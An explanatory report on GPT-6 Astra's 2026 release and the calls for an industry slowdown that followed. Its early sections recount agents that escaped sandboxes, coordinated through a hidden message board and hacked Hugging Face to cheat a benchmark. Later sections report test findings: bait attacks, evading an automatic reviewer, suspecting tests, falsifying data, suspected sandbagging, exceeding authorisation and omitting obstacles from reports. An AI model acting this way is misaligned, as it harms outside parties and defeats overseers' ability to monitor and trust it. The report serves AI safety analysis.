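Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of what criminals might do with it. Besides such misuse, OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, might attack someone's computers without being asked, as other OpenAI models had done in July. To rule that out, OpenAI had to predict how Astra would behave in situations nobody had tested, so this case is the main test of how much technical difficulty explains early release.

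### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without human help. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access.

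The sandboxes did let agents install software through a server inside OpenAI. The agents found they could leave messages for each other on this server, and that flaws in it let them reach the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
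| July 4 | Heavy agent activity brings the server down |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and later rebuilds the server |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

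METR, a research institute that investigated the incident, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were trying to cheat. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the days they went on attacking Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

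They gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) reported that they also used accounts on four other online services. Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

### Harm before any launch

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, played a smaller part. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure their full ability, and a later launch date would not have prevented any of the damage.

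The important decision was when to let the models run. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests within days of the July 5 incident. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using one in late May. Waiting until someone connected the two reports would probably have prevented the attack.

Technical difficulty explains some of this. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. But OpenAI did not run its automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning and flag misconduct, on these tests, although it was already running them on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using in late August, after the investigation, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached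 Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July may not have done as well.

OpenAI left its usual safeguards off to see how well the models could hack. This is a good reason to remove refusals but not monitoring, since a monitor can raise an alarm without affecting the model's work.

Hugging Face had no say in the tests, so the harm to it was an externality. But the agents also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the aftermath delayed its training, so even a company that cared only about itself would have wanted those monitors. OpenAI's ignorance of what its agents were doing seems to have mattered more than any indifference to others. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

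California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

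In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) writes that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The lawsuit relies on laws about public nuisance and business practices, which apply whether or not a company has released the model. A law that applied only to models on sale would not cover harm from an unreleased one.

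### From the pause to the release

After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it secured its systems. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest run on August 28.

In early August OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of the model's hacking ability, and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had done this before over cyber concerns. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reports that Sam Altman wrote that "caution is warranted" and that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI.

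On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

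The rating obliges OpenAI to protect against criminals who use the model and against the model acting on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what it added:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more firmly. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.
- It limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first.
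- It extended its monitors to public use, where they can stop an agent that seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A new Astra model must now pass alignment tests before OpenAI staff can use it, and their use is restricted at first.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, at first to businesses, so that they could fix their own flaws. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative. Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The timing would fit a race, but OpenAI had not announced a release date before the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether its rivals made it hurry. OpenAI still lost several weeks in August despite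 the competition.

### What the tests found

OpenAI modelled one of its new tests on the July attack. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag as bait (a honeypot) in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol tried to cheat by going after the bait in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, even though it completed the assigned task only 1.3% of the time.

Most of the other results, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also favoured Astra.

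| What the model did | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the bait | Hardest hacking tasks, no production safeguards | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked it | Office tasks, no production safeguards | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access block | Mostly low-stakes office tasks, no production safeguards | 64% | 19% |
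| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | Deliberately ambiguous office tasks, with the instructions users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something a reasonable user would strongly object to | 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on employees' real ones | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A score of zero doesn't prove that a behaviour never happens. A model that passes 300 out of 300 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

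The coding tasks probably come closest to ordinary use. In one, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that kept unreviewed code from going live. There were only 34 such cases, but at the same rate a million tasks would produce about 630. OpenAI cautions that the figures are a better guide to risks inside the company than to risks in public use.

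### Why outside evaluators doubted the results

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and at its highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this suspicion and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

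If Astra suspects a test in half the samples and always behaves well when it does, the test catches only half of its misbehaviour, so the true rate is twice the measured one. The 0.17% Apollo measured would become 0.34%, still about a hundred times lower than Sol's 36%.

However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. If Astra suspected one in 99.5% of runs, the true rate would be 0.17% divided by 0.005, or 34%, and Astra would be hardly better than Sol. Nobody has shown this, but researchers look for suspicion mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's did. OpenAI also compared the models after removing the coding tasks in which either one mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations, but this check would miss any suspicion the models hadn't written down.

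Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated setting that appeared to have accidental internet access. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, inventing identities and contributing useful code to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. It went outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled out using it.

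Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows nobody can get hurt, the result is less worrying. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. OpenAI released Astra while the institute was still testing how much this suspicion affected the model's behavior.

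### The dispute over releasing Astra

OpenAI argued that Astra was safer than the model it replaced. By the company's measurements, Astra stayed within its instructions more often and resisted misuse better, and it ran under monitors that OpenAI had not used in the July tests. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, customers had safer versions than the ones OpenAI was testing. The company wanted defenders to use Astra's skills as well, and it expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, including some that anyone can download.

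The comparison with Sol leaves out how much damage each failure could do. Astra had 34 serious violations in the simulated coding tasks and Sol had 73, so Sol's rate was 2.1 times as high. Astra is a much better hacker, and if its average failure does more than 2.1 times as much damage as Sol's, it is the more dangerous model even though it misbehaves less often.

Transformer, a publication about AI, called the launch irresponsible because OpenAI knew that the most important evidence for Astra's alignment was "questionable at best". Particular misbehaviours had dropped from high rates to almost nothing, but this did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the July attack. To him it looked like "whack-a-mole", in which a company suppresses each problem it finds without addressing the underlying cause.

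OpenAI's partial answer is that it built no training exercises to imitate the honeypot test, and designed the tests with the automatic reviewer and the warnings only after Astra's training was complete. Training had penalised cheating on other tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over to these tests. But the British results fit Greenblatt's view better, since Astra ignored OpenAI's bait and then attacked strangers in a different simulation.

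One OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that he was "deeply worried" about how hard the company's models were becoming to monitor, and another that he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety work it disliked. OpenAI also published most of the unflattering results itself, so managers do not seem to have hidden the risk from the board. At the launch event, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised to "withhold scaling" if monitoring got worse beyond a certain level, but Transformer pointed out that he did not define that level.

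Technical difficulty explains why nobody could settle this argument, but not why OpenAI released Astra before it was settled. Suppose the firm in the first worked example can't tell from its tests whether the chance of the $100bn loss is 0.1% or 1.9%, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 1%, so if the firm has no rival and would bear the whole loss, it still waits. It would release only if it acted on the optimistic figure, or if most of the loss would fall on someone else.

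OpenAI had reason to delay Astra by at least a few weeks, because the British institute had not finished its experiments and Apollo had asked its questions in three days. Businesses would have gone on using Sol and rivals' models in the meantime. A longer delay is harder to justify. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a capable model from suspecting that it is being tested, so another six months might have produced more results that were just as doubtful. OpenAI may well have released Astra a few weeks early, but the evidence needed to confirm this is missing.

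### GPT-6.1 Astra

Twenty-five days after that launch, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier in the day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user had authorised, and less honest about what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). The model also did not check back for further directions, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent. Persistence makes an agent useful for long projects, but it also kept the agents in July working on impossible tasks until they broke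 into another company.

The tests worked to some extent, since they found a fault before release and OpenAI acted on it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the decision, because nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI makes such choices. Both commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

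A model withheld from the public can still be unsafe for its developer to use. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as when it reached users. After July this was a practical concern, because a withheld model with internet access and a difficult task could do the same damage as the prototype had.

### Why one model passed and the next did not

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI compared each model with the one before it. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than Sol on most tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra on two that mattered, so OpenAI would release the first and hold back the second. But this comparison can't show that any of the models is safe enough, and it can lead OpenAI to release a model whose abilities have grown faster than its behaviour has improved.

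Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than a longer delay to GPT-6 Astra would have. In early September OpenAI had no public model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so a longer delay would have left it without its flagship. By the end of the month it was selling GPT-6 Astra, and it later released smaller 6.1 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra cost it the revenue from an improvement to a model it already sold.

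Customers also had a stake in the second decision. A company that hires an agent to update its accounts wants to know if the agent skipped half of them or opened files it shouldn't have. Under the test suggested by Qi's model, buyers would pay to have these faults fixed, so even a selfish developer should fix them before launch. The worst risk from GPT-6 Astra was an attack on someone who had never bought anything from OpenAI. If an externality were at work, we would expect the developer to hold back the model that lets down its customers and release the one that endangers strangers, as happened here. The contrast is imperfect, because an agent that ignores its instructions can harm strangers too, and OpenAI had spent weeks on protections for outsiders before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

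Public pressure may have been the deciding factor. OpenAI's announcement came during an industry push for a slowdown and a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when holding something back would look good. But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure on September 3, when it released GPT-6 Astra just eight days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face attack. It also confirmed the September 28 decision only after a newspaper had reported it, which is weak evidence against a publicity stunt because companies sometimes leak good news.

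The pressure could have acted earlier, through the stricter alignment requirements that OpenAI adopted after the attack. If so, OpenAI may have withheld the model because it failed a test that the company would have taken less seriously in June. Outsiders can't check this without the scores and the pass mark.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after withholding the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most of the company's alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last version released before it, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

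GPT-6.2 Astra did worse in two tests, more often failing to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that greatly reduce these omissions. That protects people who use Codex, but businesses that build their own agents on the model may not include such instructions. Either the new fault was much milder than the old one, or OpenAI will accept a fault in the model if it can limit the fault in its own products.

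Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, and that OpenAI should show the improvement holds elsewhere. Outside testers' results may also describe a version that nobody will use if the developer is still changing the model days before launch, which was a difficulty with GPT-6.2. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early users complained that the model got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing its work, and that OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

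The new model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, also reports more signs than before that the model recognised when OpenAI was testing it. Apollo's doubt about September's good results therefore applies at least as strongly to November's.

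## The September 2026 call to slow down: can rivals hold back together?

On September 12, 2026, nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed soon after. If rivalry makes developers hurry, an agreement among these four companies should help.

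### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

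In January, Amodei thought a slowdown was practically impossible because authoritarian states would keep developing AI, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were so weak, unable to deceive anyone or act on their own, that studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

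His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

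Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Puel calls Anthropic's own measures modest. An on-site evaluator doesn't slow development, but without one, outsiders couldn't check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

### What his rivals agreed to

Many people in the industry already held this view. In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. It had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. Also in July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become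 commonplace, as Sloan records.

A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump, by contrast, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

Endorsing the essay did not commit anyone to a speed limit or a date. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the petition, said that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still "much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Outsiders could hardly detect such a slowdown, because progress would still speed up and they would have to know how much more it would have sped up otherwise.

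### Objections to the plan

Amodei himself raised the objection about China in January, and its strength depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Suppose they are six months behind and continue at full speed, while American companies drop to half speed. The Chinese developers catch up after a year, at a level the Americans would otherwise have reached in six months. The slowdown has therefore delayed that level by six months, which is the length of the American lead. A leader acting alone can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind, so the extra year or two that Amodei wants requires either a long lead or some Chinese cooperation.

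A slowdown at the frontier also gives developers of open models, whose files anyone can download, time to catch up. But later entrants copy the leader's research, so slowing the leader may slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. Embedded evaluators also can't supervise thousands of people running copies of open models on their own machines.

Others suspect the large companies of protecting themselves. Critics of the July petition accused its supporters of wanting rules that suit established firms, and asked why they needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief thought the critics had a point, but also saw the dispute as a hopeful sign that people were paying attention. Smaller labs were already unhappy with Washington. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies and produced a voluntary framework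 for federal reviews of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were annoyed because the government didn't make the rules public. Limits that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small firms, but would still hinder any that tried to catch up.

The evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic invited them and could end the arrangement, so they may hesitate to publish something that would make it withdraw their access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would remove much of this problem, especially if the companies didn't choose which ones.

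### What happened by December

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| September | The White House takes steps towards a hotline with China | Reports of AI incidents |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it is withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing of other companies |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Controls and audits, all voluntary |
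| November 9 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Outside tests "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes principles for a US law | Nothing unless Congress acts |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

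Countries including France and Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He described Anthropic's latest voluntary measures as first steps towards following these principles, which the company hopes to formalise over time. He still considers a full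 pause neither feasible nor desirable.

The clearest change to a release in these months came when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company attributed that to the model's behaviour in tests, not to an agreement with rivals. One of the model's problems was that it was too persistent. A day after shelving it, on the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Changes to training are harder to judge because companies don't publish their schedules. OpenAI did disclose training pauses, but they came in the summer, before Amodei's essay, and followed the company's own security failure.

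### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A promise by rivals to delay their products could look like the first kind.

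Felstead (2026) warned about this in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint pause. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he argues that the legal risk may also deter companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when doing so would clearly help.

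In the earlier model of release dates, two firms that agree to wait each earn about two thirds more than they do by racing. That kind of gain is the usual motive for a cartel. The delay also gives buyers a better product and reduces harm to the public, but the firms would have to persuade a court of this.

Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, as it already does for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Short of that, Lawfare suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That guidance would help joint research more than a joint slowdown, because a slowdown restricts what companies sell.

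### When would selfish firms slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed as safety research and institutions improve. If the more advanced firm goes above this level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

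For example, suppose racing adds 40 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and takes 30 points off its rival's. Suppose also that the safe level rises at half the racing speed and that firms discount future profit at 15% a year. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep to the safe level (pacing).

Pacing forever is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) times that profit, where λ is the yearly risk of disaster when firms go above the safe level. For simplicity, λ is the same however far above that level they go.

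| Yearly risk, λ | Value to each firm if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 3.3 | 10 | Pacing, but not racing by both |

At a risk of 3%, the firms value the extra growth more than their safety. Each firm can secure at least 12.5 by racing, whatever its rival does, so a promise to pace forever would not last.

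At 10% both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. A firm that speeds up gets no useful lead over a watchful rival, because the rival immediately speeds up too, and both end up with 6.7 instead of 10. But if the rival is going to race anyway, slowing down removes the danger only briefly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows until its rival catches up, then has to race again and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

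If the risk of losing everything is 25%, the leader has a reason to slow down even if its rival never will. Racing adds 20 points a year (half of 40) to the leader's profit growth, which doesn't make up for that risk. The leader is the only firm above the safe level, so stopping at that level removes the danger until the rival catches up.

The two turning points are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed at which the safe level rises, as a fraction of racing speed, α is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit, and β is the effect of its rival's progress. In the example, the turning points are 5% and 20%. If the safe level rose at 80% of racing speed instead of half, they would fall to 2% and 8%, because firms would gain less from racing. Safety research therefore makes restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

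The firms in this model consider only their own profits. They race when the risk of disaster is 3% a year, even though a disaster might harm everyone else far more than it harms them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted losses to society. The externality can therefore keep rivals racing even when they can observe and respond to each other's every move.

Pacing may also fail if the firms start too far above the safe level. With a 10% risk, they would pause for up to about 3.2 years while safety caught up. If safety needed longer, they would race, because by pausing they would lose too much growth and still face the danger for too long. The model also assumes that safety advances as fast during a pause as it would without one. Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests it would advance more slowly, because researchers may need more capable models to learn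 how to make them safe.

### Disagreement about the risk

Both firms in the model know the true risk. Real developers have to guess, and if their guesses differ, one optimistic firm can be enough to start a race that the other does not want. Suppose one firm believes the risk is 3% and the other believes it is 10%. The first races because it expects to gain from racing. The second would like to pace, but it is better off racing too because its rival will race whatever it does.

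Whether competing firms rush or hold back therefore depends partly on what they believe about the risk, and those beliefs can differ so much because the risk is technically difficult to assess. Even if the market stayed the same, better evidence could end a race by showing that the risk is high or start one by showing that it is low.

### Why secret progress makes restraint harder

A company can respond only to progress it knows its rivals have made. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it.

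Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that secretly races therefore builds a lead before its rival notices. Once the rival starts racing too, both move at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

In the example above, with a risk of 10%, pacing can last with a delay of up to 3.3 years. With a risk of 6%, it can last with a delay of only about eight months, because the firms have less to lose from a race. Racing together remains possible however short the delay. If the risk is above 20%, pacing can last however long the delay.

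Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend them. But that works only if rivals learn what the evaluators see. Sharing details of unreleased models with competitors would expose trade secrets and might raise the antitrust problem again. An evaluator could instead publish only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit.

### A race played by people

Theory can show that a race makes sense, but not that people would run one. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, had 338 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round:

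| | Opponent chooses safe | Opponent chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average was nine. The player in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But the winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which he had chosen unsafe. For a winner who always chose unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who came second always kept his points from the rounds.

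These rules strongly reward a small lead. If both players choose safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one of them instead chooses unsafe once, he wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, his chance of losing everything is only 10%, so his expected score is about 99 points.

The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

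The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions was that people copied their opponent. Someone who otherwise had an even chance of choosing unsafe would do so about 65% of the time if the opponent had just done it. People who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did choose unsafe more often overall. After a round in which both had played safe, being one step ahead lowered a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 43%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. The estimated effect is reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, as being a step ahead made them slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

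Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment can't show how people would have behaved with less competition, because every participant had a rival and played for the same prize. It also doesn't test Fudenberg and Koh's theory, because in that theory a disaster hurts both firms, while in the experiment only a winner could lose everything.

### The same race played by language models

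In August, a larger team including Fernández Domingos and Han had seven AI models play the game and added versions with three to five players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). They found no common strategy among the models. Two models could choose the unsafe option equally often but respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

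Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Models could recite the rules well but still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the value of a choice. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or just renaming its two options, sometimes changed what it did. Because renaming the "safe" option can change a model's choice, its play is poor evidence of how a company would behave, or even of how the same model would behave in a real race.

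Neither game is much like a decision at OpenAI or Google. The players had two options, could not negotiate, and always saw their opponent's last move, whereas companies often can't see what a rival has done. They had no board, regulator or staff to object, and their choices didn't harm anyone outside the game. Companies may still tend to copy a rival's unsafe move, because executives also watch what their competitors get away with. OpenAI's safety framework even has a clause on rivals that allows for this. But a company's decision passes through many people and takes months, so the size of the effect in a nine-round game is weak evidence of its size in the industry.

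### Pressure from investors

While their leaders called for restraint, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising enormous sums. Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked in late September. Basu, citing Reuters, writes that it laid out a path to a valuation above $2tn and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30bn from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4tn.

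Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the July petition, raises the concern that the two companies will rush because of competition, debt and the need to justify their valuations.

Even a joint delay would be expensive. If investors discount profits at 12% a year, pushing all of a $2tn company's profits back by three months lowers its value by about $56bn. A company that waited alone would also lose customers. But investors lose everything if a disaster destroys the company, so they should accept the $56bn loss if the delay cuts the chance of such a disaster by about three percentage points. Investors who hold shares in several rivals have even more reason to want a joint delay, since they gain nothing when one of their companies takes customers from another.

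So raising money from investors need not make firms rush, and impatience is the greater danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk grows as firms move further above the safe level, firms that care less about the distant future are more likely to race. A stock market listing could make a firm less patient if its managers begin to worry about each quarter's results.

Neither company's statement to investors is strong evidence of caution. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly because shareholders can sue over any they omit. Postponing its listing may have cost OpenAI something, but less than it seems if private investors supplied the money instead. A listing so soon after the Hugging Face attack would also have raised awkward questions.

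### A trapped industry, or statements that cost nothing?

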